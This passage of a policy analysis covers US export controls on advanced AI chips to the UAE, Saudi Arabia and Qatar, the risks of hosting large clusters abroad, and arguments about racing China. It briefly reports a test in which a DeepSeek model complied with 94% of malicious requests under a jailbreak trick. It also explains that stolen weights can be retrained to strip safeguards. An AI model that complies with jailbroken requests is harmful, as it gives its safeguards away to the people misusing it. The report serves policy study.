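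A sale that made G42 an American company could damage its business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing power that stays under their legal and political control. That promise would be hard to keep after the sale, because American police with a warrant can obtain an American company's data wherever it is stored. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the company.

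Saudi Arabia has only a license, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. EnterpriseAM reported that Park attributed the difference from the UAE partly to the UAE's closer defense ties and partly to its compliance record, since BIS keeps an export control officer there.

On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a much larger approval for Qatar. It agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, 100,000 of them for the state AI company QAI and 200,000 for American companies' data centers in Qatar. The terms are in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's new term for AI.

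The department did not name the chip. If all 300,000 were B300s, they would have the computing power of about 1 million H100s, nearly as much as Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad.

| Decision | What buyers could get | What Washington could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | About 50,000 to 100,000 H100s per Tier 2 country, and more for approved companies | Everything above the caps, and the best closed models' weights |
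| UAE framework, May 2025 | A plan for about 500,000 chips a year | Every chip, until BIS licensed it |
| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | All further chips, and undelivered ones if it revoked a license |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | No fixed limit for exempt buyers | Chips for other buyers, and for G42 and Core42 after April 6, 2027 |
| Qatar deal, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Chips it has not yet authorized, and all chips after 2028 |

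The remote access rule of November 2026 gives Washington more leverage over all these buyers, because its limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies to Gulf data centers. The July exemption does not override BIS's end-use rules, so it does not entitle G42 to buy chips for renting large amounts of computing power to Alibaba.

The US government still has legal power over future deliveries in every case, but using it has become more awkward. BIS can block a sale by rejecting a license application, whereas revoking the UAE's new status would require it to rewrite a published rule and offend a military partner. G42's exemption has an expiry date, so BIS can renegotiate it without revoking anything. The UAE also has leverage through its stakes in American AI companies and through G42's American investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

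### Whether refusal would send these buyers to Huawei

Supporters of Gulf sales often argue that if Washington refuses, Huawei will supply the chips. Huawei can do that only if it has enough chips to export and they are good enough for the data centers the Gulf states want to build.

In 2025 Huawei tried to sell a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. It offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of its best, the Ascend 910C. More than a year later it had not completed a sale.

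Huawei's bid for Egyptian government data centers in August 2026 was more serious. The company offered 2,008 chips, at least 1,408 of them from its top Ascend 950 series, and promised to finish the work in 12 months. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

The quantities are tiny beside the Gulf approvals. The Ascend 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000, so even if every chip offered to Egypt were of that type, the whole order would equal about 300 B300s. This is how many Ascend 950s it would take to match the American approvals:

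| American approval | Ascend 950s needed | Share of Huawei's expected 2026 output of 1.5 million AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300s for G42 | About 236,000 | 16% |
| 300,000 chips for Qatar, if all are B300s | About 2 million | 135% |

Huawei's chairman has ruled out exports on this scale for now. In September 2026 Eric Xu said the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei does supply limited volumes to some countries where demand is especially strong. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, which a company looking for customers would be unlikely to do.

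If Washington had refused G42 and Humain in 2025, Huawei could not have replaced the American chips. Even if Beijing had ordered Huawei to try, each chip it sent to the Gulf would have been one fewer for a Chinese lab. The buyers would more likely have built less or waited. They could also have put their chips in the United States, as Core42 is already doing in New York, though that would not have given them an industry at home.

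The argument is stronger for small orders. Some governments want only a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which Huawei can supply. Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project despite an American warning about them (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Orders like these could give Huawei experience abroad and customers who would buy again once it can make more chips. That is a reason for Washington to approve small sales quickly, but it does not justify sales of hundreds of thousands of chips.

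Chinese technology is also well established in the Gulf even without Huawei's AI chips. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers and supplied telecom networks there, and The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reported that much of this infrastructure is still running. Chinese developers also release capable models for free, and Gulf companies can run them on Nvidia chips. A Gulf data center that uses American chips instead of Huawei's can therefore still run Chinese AI.

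### Diversion and ties to Beijing

Critics worry that China will obtain chips sold to the Gulf or use them remotely. The UAE is a major trading hub, and smugglers can use its shipping links. BIS responded in its July rule that its officer in the UAE works with Emirati authorities to stop diversion, and the Qatar deal requires checks on customers and on physical and remote access. Blocking sales to the Gulf would not end smuggling either. Carnegie observed that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023.

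The possibility that G42 might serve Chinese customers is a harder problem, and it was partly why American officials argued over the company's licenses. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the July exemption ends that debate because there are no longer any applications to review. When another company asks to join the exempt list, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide and must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser, but the published procedure does not mention the Pentagon.

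Critics also doubt that G42 cut its ties with China. In July 2024 Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over management of G42's Shanghai fund, which still held stakes in ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, according to EnterpriseAM. G42 gave up the fund, as it had promised, but the Chinese investments stayed under Abu Dhabi's management. Other Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Washington has therefore obtained less than the break with China's technology industry that Carnegie recommended.

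The most serious allegation is that China improved its missiles with technology from G42. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cited a Financial Times report that American intelligence officials under President Biden believed this. Outsiders cannot check the intelligence. If the claim is correct, the main danger is that G42 might pass on knowledge, which inspectors would not detect by counting chips.

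### The World Liberty investment

The Senate Democrats' report also alleges a conflict of interest. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Aryam Investment 1, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. The family of Steve Witkoff, whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy, reportedly received at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

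In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. A stablecoin's issuer can earn interest on the dollars that back it. At 4% a year, $2 billion earns $80 million, and Bloomberg calculated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

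The Democrats listed ten later government actions that benefited the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion Rule and G42's chip approval, and said these actions raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the criticism when BIS issued the July rule. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. In the rule, BIS justified the UAE's new status by citing the country's military cooperation, trade and investment, and export controls.

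The order of events does not prove that the investment influenced the decisions. Ending the Diffusion Rule helped more than 100 countries, and American chip companies had wanted it gone. In November 2025, Humain was cleared to buy as many chips as G42, and Qatar later got a larger approval than either. The Biden administration had also encouraged G42's partnership with Microsoft, although it worried about giving G42 large numbers of chips.

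The July rule is harder to explain through such comparisons, because no other Gulf state received the same status. Defense ties and the war with Iran are plausible reasons. But a business partner of the president's family chaired one of the companies the rule exempted, and officials who distrusted G42 no longer had license reviews in which to object.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who is a director at the consulting firm McLarty Associates, doubted this would reverse the policy, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

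## What changes when a large training cluster stands on foreign soil

Two-thirds of the chips that Washington agreed to authorize for Qatar will go to American companies, so the buyer's identity is not much of a worry, but the chips will still be in Qatar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) noted that chips located in one country can be used from another, because customers can work remotely.

Four kinds of control matter once the chips are in place. The owner can sell them or decide who uses them. The operator runs the machines day to day and can limit what they do. The host country's police can enter the building, and its army has to defend it. Suppliers and their governments can stop sending spare parts, software updates and new chips. Americans usually have all four kinds of control over a data center in Texas, but Washington's power over the Malaysian data centers that serve ByteDance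 comes mostly from its ability to cut off supplies.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. The plan was for a 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of data centers. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Several parties share control of it:

| Kind of control | Who has it at Stargate UAE |
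|---|---|
| Ownership of the chips | Probably G42 |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle, under G42's plan |
| Law and soldiers | The UAE, with American troops at a nearby air base |
| Spare parts, software and new chips | Nvidia and other American suppliers, under BIS's rules |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and the second from EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. If G42 became an American company to keep its chip exemption, the first row would change but the third would not. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) also reserve the campus for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

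OpenAI had been due to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI still listed the cluster's running capacity as zero. It projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. These dates are uncertain because its newest satellite image was a year old, but more recent reports suggest progress. In May the UAE's ambassador said the first advanced chips had reached the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August a Khazna executive described two enclosed 100-megawatt buildings where equipment was being installed (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

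The data centers now operating in the six Gulf states have a combined capacity of about 1,056 megawatts, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. The first phase, Stargate UAE, would nearly double that by itself.

### How many chips a gigawatt holds

Companies announce data centers in megawatts, while export licenses count chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain has published both numbers for the same orders, which EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reported. Dividing power by chips gives the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

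| Order or estimate | Chips | Power | Power per chip | Chips per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, Nvidia Blackwell | 6,000 | 14 MW | 2.3 kW | About 430,000 |
| Humain, Nvidia Rubin | 21,000 | 70 MW | 3.3 kW | About 300,000 |
| Global AI, Blackwell, New York | 7,000 | 16 MW | 2.3 kW | About 440,000 |
| TrendForce, one Blackwell server | 72 | 0.14 MW | 1.9 kW | About 510,000 |

The third row uses a company statement by Global AI (2026). The fourth uses an estimate in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), which may be higher because it counts only server power.

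The full 5 gigawatts would therefore hold about 2.1 million Blackwells or 1.5 million Rubins. At the 2025 framework's rate of 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would need three to four years to buy that many.

A gigawatt can power fewer Rubin chips than earlier chips, but the Rubins provide more computing power in total. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to match 253,000 H100s and the whole gigawatt to match about 2 million, which would make the later buildings about 75% more powerful per megawatt. Two million H100 equivalents is more than two-fifths of what the Institute for Progress estimates all of China has now.

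A 1-gigawatt cluster would not be the world's largest. In November 2026 Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

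The complete campus would be more than twice as large as any American site on Epoch AI's list, but everything after the first gigawatt "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

### Power, money and nearby users

The main argument for building abroad is that American developers can't get electricity fast enough at home. The National cited about 2,300 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the American grid. That number overstates the problem because most of the projects are proposed power plants and batteries, many of which will never be built. But a new AI campus can wait years for a connection. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

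The UAE does not have spare power either. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers used in 2025, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. The country is building new supply, including a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, should deliver another gigawatt around the clock.

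Cheap electricity matters less than getting it early. Data centers in Abu Dhabi pay an estimated 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Al Bayan, so a cluster drawing a full gigawatt all year would pay about

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.07 ≈ $610 million

Epoch AI puts the cost of building and equipping Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, that is about $7.6 billion a year, so even free electricity would cut the total annual cost by less than a tenth. Opening a year earlier could be worth much more than the savings on electricity.

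Recent American projects weaken the claim that only foreign sites can open quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had secured 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a target it had set for 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It had contracted 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days. The contracted capacity may not be running yet, but OpenAI evidently found suppliers willing to promise the power.

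Between September 4 and November 26, 2026, SpaceX turned an empty site in Texas into a complex with several large buildings, according to *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026). The site will have its own 750-megawatt gas plant, initially with 35 turbines, and will not use the grid. A working cluster needs more than buildings, and few companies could copy such a project. By comparison, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will have taken about 18 months from land clearing if they open in December.

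Foreign capital is a second attraction. Stargate UAE costs tens of billions of dollars, and American companies don't have to raise all of it themselves. However, Gulf investors can also invest in American sites. According to EnterpriseAM, G42's Core42 is expanding its New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

Supporters also argue that data centers in the UAE would be close to many users, since almost half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip over that distance takes at least 32 milliseconds. A round trip between Abu Dhabi and a data center in Virginia, about 11,300 kilometers away, takes at least 113 milliseconds. The difference could matter for a live voice conversation, but not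 much for a written answer that takes several seconds to generate. Training a model doesn't involve users waiting for a response, so this argument supports building data centers abroad to run models, not to train them.

It is also unclear who the nearby customers will be. EconoTimes reported that G42 has named no overseas customers for the campus. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has reserved 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client, and its first international anchor customer is Nebius, itself a cloud company.

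### Who argues against it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded an AI investment firm, argued early against building clusters in the Gulf in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought foreign governments could steal the weights of the most advanced models, or seize the data centers once the AI race became intense, and that even an unspoken threat would give them influence over AI. He compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s and argued that American natural gas could power the clusters instead. SpaceX's Texas project follows much the same plan.

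Amodei was less alarmed in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that undemocratic governments could in principle seize large data centers in their countries, but he worried more about China, which develops its own models. Anthropic has interests on both sides, since it competes for computing power and MGX is one of its investors.

Egan (2025) took a middle position in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from the think tank CNAS. She wanted to keep training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying partners such as the UAE with less powerful computing. She supported more data centers in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the region from overtaking the United States.

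### Stolen weights

A data center that serves a model has a complete copy of the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) explained.

Hackers and dishonest employees can steal model weights from a cluster in the United States too. A cluster abroad is also exposed to the host government, which can seize the servers or order local staff to help it take the weights. Encryption protects against someone who copies a drive, provided that the developer keeps the keys elsewhere, but it is less reliable against a government that can open the servers and spend months examining them.

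A limit on outgoing data would also help protect model weights. At 10 megabits per second, sending out one terabyte takes about nine days, which gives the operator time to notice. This works better for a training cluster than for one that must send answers to millions of users, and it doesn't stop someone from leaving the building with a drive. The surest safeguard is to keep the best models' weights out of the country, but then the cluster can't train or serve those models.

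### Seizure by the host

If the UAE seized the cluster, it would have working chips immediately. American suppliers could cut off spare parts, software updates and new chips, but this would take effect slowly. If 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about three-quarters would still work after three years.

Chips seized by a host government would fall behind newer clusters before they stopped working. The computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a cluster that was the largest when it was seized would have only an eighth of the computing power of the largest one 21 months later. A host government that wants to keep receiving new chips therefore has a strong reason not to seize the ones already there.

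The threat of withholding future chips deters a host country least when seizing the cluster would matter most. A host that believed the computing power already on its soil could give it a decisive advantage within months would care less about later deliveries. Washington would also lose the deterrent if it had already cut off supplies over another dispute. A remote off switch would make seizure less useful, but Nvidia opposes such switches as a security risk.

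The host can also apply pressure in milder ways. State-backed companies supply the electricity, and local authorities can order inspections. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said data centers "have to be secured as sovereign assets", in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He wanted protection to cover every vendor with remote access to the centers' systems. Such protection is ordinary security practice, but American companies would also rely on remote access to keep control of a cluster.

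### Repression and the loss of an industry

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's essay described four ways an autocracy could use AI against its own people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and AI strategic advisers. The UAE's government will probably be a major user of the new capacity. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE could connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced models.

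American operators can check their customers, monitor how they use the models and cut off a government that abuses one. They can't do any of this if G42 runs downloaded Chinese models on chips it operates itself. Moving OpenAI's cluster to Texas wouldn't help either, because many kinds of surveillance need far fewer chips than a training cluster has. For this kind of abuse, the number of chips a government owns outright matters more than the cluster's location.

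The danger to American industry is more distant. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centers, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 planned, according to the property firm JLL, cited by EnterpriseAM. OpenAI alone has secured 10 gigawatts in the United States. The UAE has promised to match its domestic spending with investment in the United States, which helps keep construction in America but doesn't limit how much American companies build abroad. The administration has not replaced the Diffusion Rule's requirement that approved American cloud companies keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

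### What the Iran war showed

Most of these arguments concern what a host government might do, but a third country can also damage data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

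AWS divides each region into zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. A region can keep working if it loses one zone, but the UAE region lost two of its three. Several large banks and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions. Water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage from the drones.

In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

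Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they lost a training cluster but had a recent copy in another country, they might have to redo only hours or days of work. But they could not easily replace the machines. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion, and few places have 100,000 advanced chips to spare.

American involvement can also attract an attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment on the claim. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran attacked during the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The American troops there may make the UAE less likely to seize the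 cluster, but they also give Iran another reason to fire at the area.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE is reworking the campus. The first phase will go ahead with some added protection, but the rest will probably become a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, interceptors for drones and missiles, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Khazna said its existing data centers had kept running throughout the conflict and that construction had not been delayed.

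Spreading the chips across several sites protects against losing them all at once, but it makes the campus less useful for training. Splitting up the chips in a large training run can reduce performance, as The National pointed out, and each additional site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Smaller sites are much better suited to answering users' questions, since each can work independently. The war may therefore push the UAE toward the kind of computing that Egan was willing to put there.

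Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute noted that Ukraine has also built computing infrastructure under fire. Ukraine's experience suggests that cloud services can survive a war, but it is weaker evidence that a single cluster worth tens of billions of dollars would.

### Serving foreign customers from the United States

American companies could instead keep the chips at home and rent them to foreign customers. AI Frontiers argued that this would bring in steady revenue and let American providers check who their customers are. Providers could also stop prohibited work, such as a very large training run, and let customers use American models without giving them the weights.

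Keeping the chips in the United States and renting out access to them would largely prevent a foreign government from seizing them or gaining physical access to them. It would not stop hacking or distillation. Washington would also need a separate restriction to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips, since the November 2026 rule doesn't cover rentals inside the United States.

The main practical objection to serving foreign customers from American data centers is that it takes up power that American customers then can't use, so this alternative works only if the United States can keep building quickly. Egan suggested using close allies such as Britain and Australia to relieve the shortage. But allied sites have problems too. The Decoder reported that OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

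Foreign governments worry about putting their computing on American soil, just as Americans worry about putting theirs abroad. American courts could demand their data, and a president could cut off their service. One possible solution is a "digital embassy", a data center that operates under the customer country's laws. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet. A digital embassy would protect data from the host's legal demands, but the host could still turn off the electricity.

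For customers that only want good AI services, renting from the United States is probably the safer choice. Renting is a poor substitute for governments that want their own industry, and if that were the only option, Washington would have less to offer them in return for investment or for giving up Chinese equipment.

Egan's compromise, which would keep advanced training in the United States and allow less powerful computing abroad, would need a dividing line that is updated repeatedly. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will be modest by American standards when they open, but in early June 2025 they would have been the most powerful AI data center in the world.

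## The objection that restraint disarms only one side

People who oppose a limit on AI often object that it would bind their own country and leave its rival free. In the debate over chips, people use this asymmetric-disarmament objection to support opposite conclusions, with some arguing against safety rules for American labs and others against selling chips to China. Critics of denial apply the objection from China's side, arguing that China will never sign an agreement that keeps only China weak.

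### Slowing down at home

If American labs paused for a year and Chinese labs kept working, the Chinese labs would catch up and then take the lead. Dangerous systems would still arrive, somewhat later and probably from less cautious developers, and Washington would have less say over how anyone used them.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less cautious. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these labs, but it also cited a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

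Amodei, who campaigns for safety rules, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the argument about China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump goes further and opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred word for AI.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that safety rules cost too little to matter. He estimated that a lab might spend $25 million on testing a model that costs at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%, and he added another 1% for the next round of rules. A tenfold advantage in training compute would then shrink to about 9.8-fold. By the lead-time formula, with usable compute growing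 13-fold a year, the lead would shrink by about three days.

Alexander contrasted this with chip sales. He cited a projection that the United States would add 10 times as much computing power as China in 2026, or only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of newer chips. Sales on that scale never happened, partly because Beijing blocked most imports of the H200. But his comparison does show that it is inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting large chip sales to it. He named David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as someone who held both positions.

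Alexander's estimate covers disclosure and testing rules, not a pause. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has since proposed mandatory outside testing, with the government able to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. If the government blocked a model for six months, the delay could use up most of a seven-month lead. The objection, though weak against disclosure and testing rules, is therefore much stronger against rules that can stop a release.

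### Selling without a binding commitment

The case against sales is that a delivered chip works for years, but the goodwill it was meant to create may not last. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, made this argument to the writer Sebastian Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. McGuire said the United States could agree with China on shared dangers without first supplying its main adversary with the technology. He doubted that China would keep its side of a bargain if it pulled ahead after receiving that technology.

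The H200 decision fits this description, because none of BIS's conditions required Beijing or Chinese labs to do anything about AI safety. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that China hawks had explained an earlier loosening of the controls as an attempt to win trade concessions. Even if they were right, such concessions would not restrain anyone's AI development.

This is an argument against selling unconditionally, but it has much less force against selling in stages, with each delivery depending on a commitment that inspectors can check.

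### Asking China to accept second place

Jake Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" has no end point, so nothing China did would satisfy it. An agreement to freeze AI development would also freeze the American lead. A Chinese leader who expects AI to decide military power would therefore have good reason to refuse to sign it, build a domestic chip industry, and race to catch up.

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but has come to doubt them. He told McGuire that Washington could have treated terrorists and rogue states as the main threat and asked China to help control the spread of AI, but that it gave up that partnership by cutting off China's chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly described an early American concern about misuse of AI in general turning into a policy of slowing China.

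McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered joint management and rejected it. Officials thought they could keep a large advantage, which they considered much safer. They also thought Chinese leaders saw arms control as a tool the United States had used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

One can support the controls and still worry about how Washington justifies them. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought an aggressively adversarial framing would make good outcomes less likely.

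### How a lead could pay for a pause

Amodei answers the objection to domestic restraint by arguing that denying China chips lets the United States slow down without falling behind. If the United States were two years ahead, he told ChinaTalk, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. It could also extend its lead by speeding up its own work, but that would leave less time to be careful. Holding China back partly avoids this trade-off.

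Suppose the leader stops completely. Its rival is L months behind, which means it still has to make the progress that the leader made in its last L months. If the rival moves at a fraction r of the leader's former pace, it draws level after

longest pause = L ÷ r

An eight-month lead over a rival moving at half pace allows a pause of 16 months. A four-month lead over a rival moving at 0.8 of the leader's pace allows only five. These numbers are illustrative, as are the paces in the table:

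| Lead (L) | Rival's pace (r) | Longest pause | Lead left after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.0 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 13 months | 1.0 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 0.5 | 16 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 1.0 | 7 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 0.8 | 5 months | None; the rival is about a month ahead |

Denial can help by lengthening the lead and by slowing the rival during the pause. Both effects together explain why the 16-month pause is more than three times as long as the five-month one, although the lead is only twice as long.

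The first row uses Amodei's two-year lead, which the United States has never had in the period Epoch AI measured. The fourth uses the average lag of Chinese models since 2023. That lag has stayed fairly stable, which suggests that Chinese labs have moved at roughly the American pace. With that lag and pace, Amodei's six months of safety work would use up almost the whole lead.

A pause might slow China, however, because Chinese labs have kept up partly by copying American models. Once they had copied everything available, they would have to make further progress themselves. If their pace then fell by half, a seven-month lead would last up to 14 months.

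### What breaks the sum

A rival that stole the leader's model weights would catch up at once and could keep improving the model while the leader paused. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company then met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not a determined government.

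Distillation is slower but harder to prevent, since a lab that pauses training usually still wants to sell access to its best model. If distillation cuts a 13-month lead to seven months, the longest possible pause shrinks in the same proportion. The leader could withdraw the model from sale, but it would lose revenue that it might need to pay for its chips.

The calculation also assumes that the leader will pause. Mallaby said the head of a major AI lab, who wanted time to win the race, had told him that the controls needed to slow China for only three or four years, after which "we're done". Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months and says it would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but the company doesn't commit in its paper to pausing for any of that time. thezvi criticized Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, objecting that Amodei had essentially affirmed a commitment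 to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

American labs also race one another. If one paused alone, it would lose its place to an American competitor long before China caught up. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all American labs, whereas no law can bind both the United States and China. But a law that only blocks releases would protect the public from better models without stopping labs from training them internally.

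Scher and Thiergart (2024) accepted a version of Amodei's reasoning in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They noted that strong chip controls and very secure model weights might let the United States govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, without a treaty, at least in the short term.

Better algorithms limit how long a lead in computing power could last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a country with a tenth of the necessary computing power would have enough in seven to 25 months. A lead can allow a pause of some months, but longer restraint needs the rival's agreement.

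### When mutual restraint is stable

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of chips with built-in verification, used a simple game to ask when two powers would keep such an agreement. Each side can keep to the limits or secretly break them. If the other side detects the violation, both race. The agreement holds if cheating has a lower expected value than keeping it:

V × (1 − d) × p < 1

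Here mutual restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth V, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides is d, and the chance that the first side to cheat wins is p.

Aarne and Petrie's example sets V at 1.5 and d at 10%. Suppose inspectors detect cheating fairly quickly, so that the cheater has a 60% chance of winning. If both sides race from the start, assume each has an even chance. The American payoff comes first in each box:

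| | China keeps to the limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps to the limits** | 1, 1 | 0.54, 0.81 |
| **United States races** | 0.81, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.68 |

If each side expects the other to keep to the limits, neither gains by cheating, because cheating yields 0.81 and restraint yields 1. But if each expects the other to race, racing is better, because it yields 0.68 and restraint yields only 0.54. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each needs to be confident that the other will keep to the limits.

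Verification provides that confidence and also makes cheating less rewarding. If a secret project could run long enough to have a 90% chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.22 and the agreement would collapse. With these values, the agreement holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning stays below 74%.

A country with a lead has less reason to want an agreement. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning an open race, racing is worth 1.08 to the United States and 0.27 to China. China would accept an agreement worth 1 to each country, but the United States would refuse unless China offered more. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, racing would be worth 0.96 to the United States, so it would sign too.

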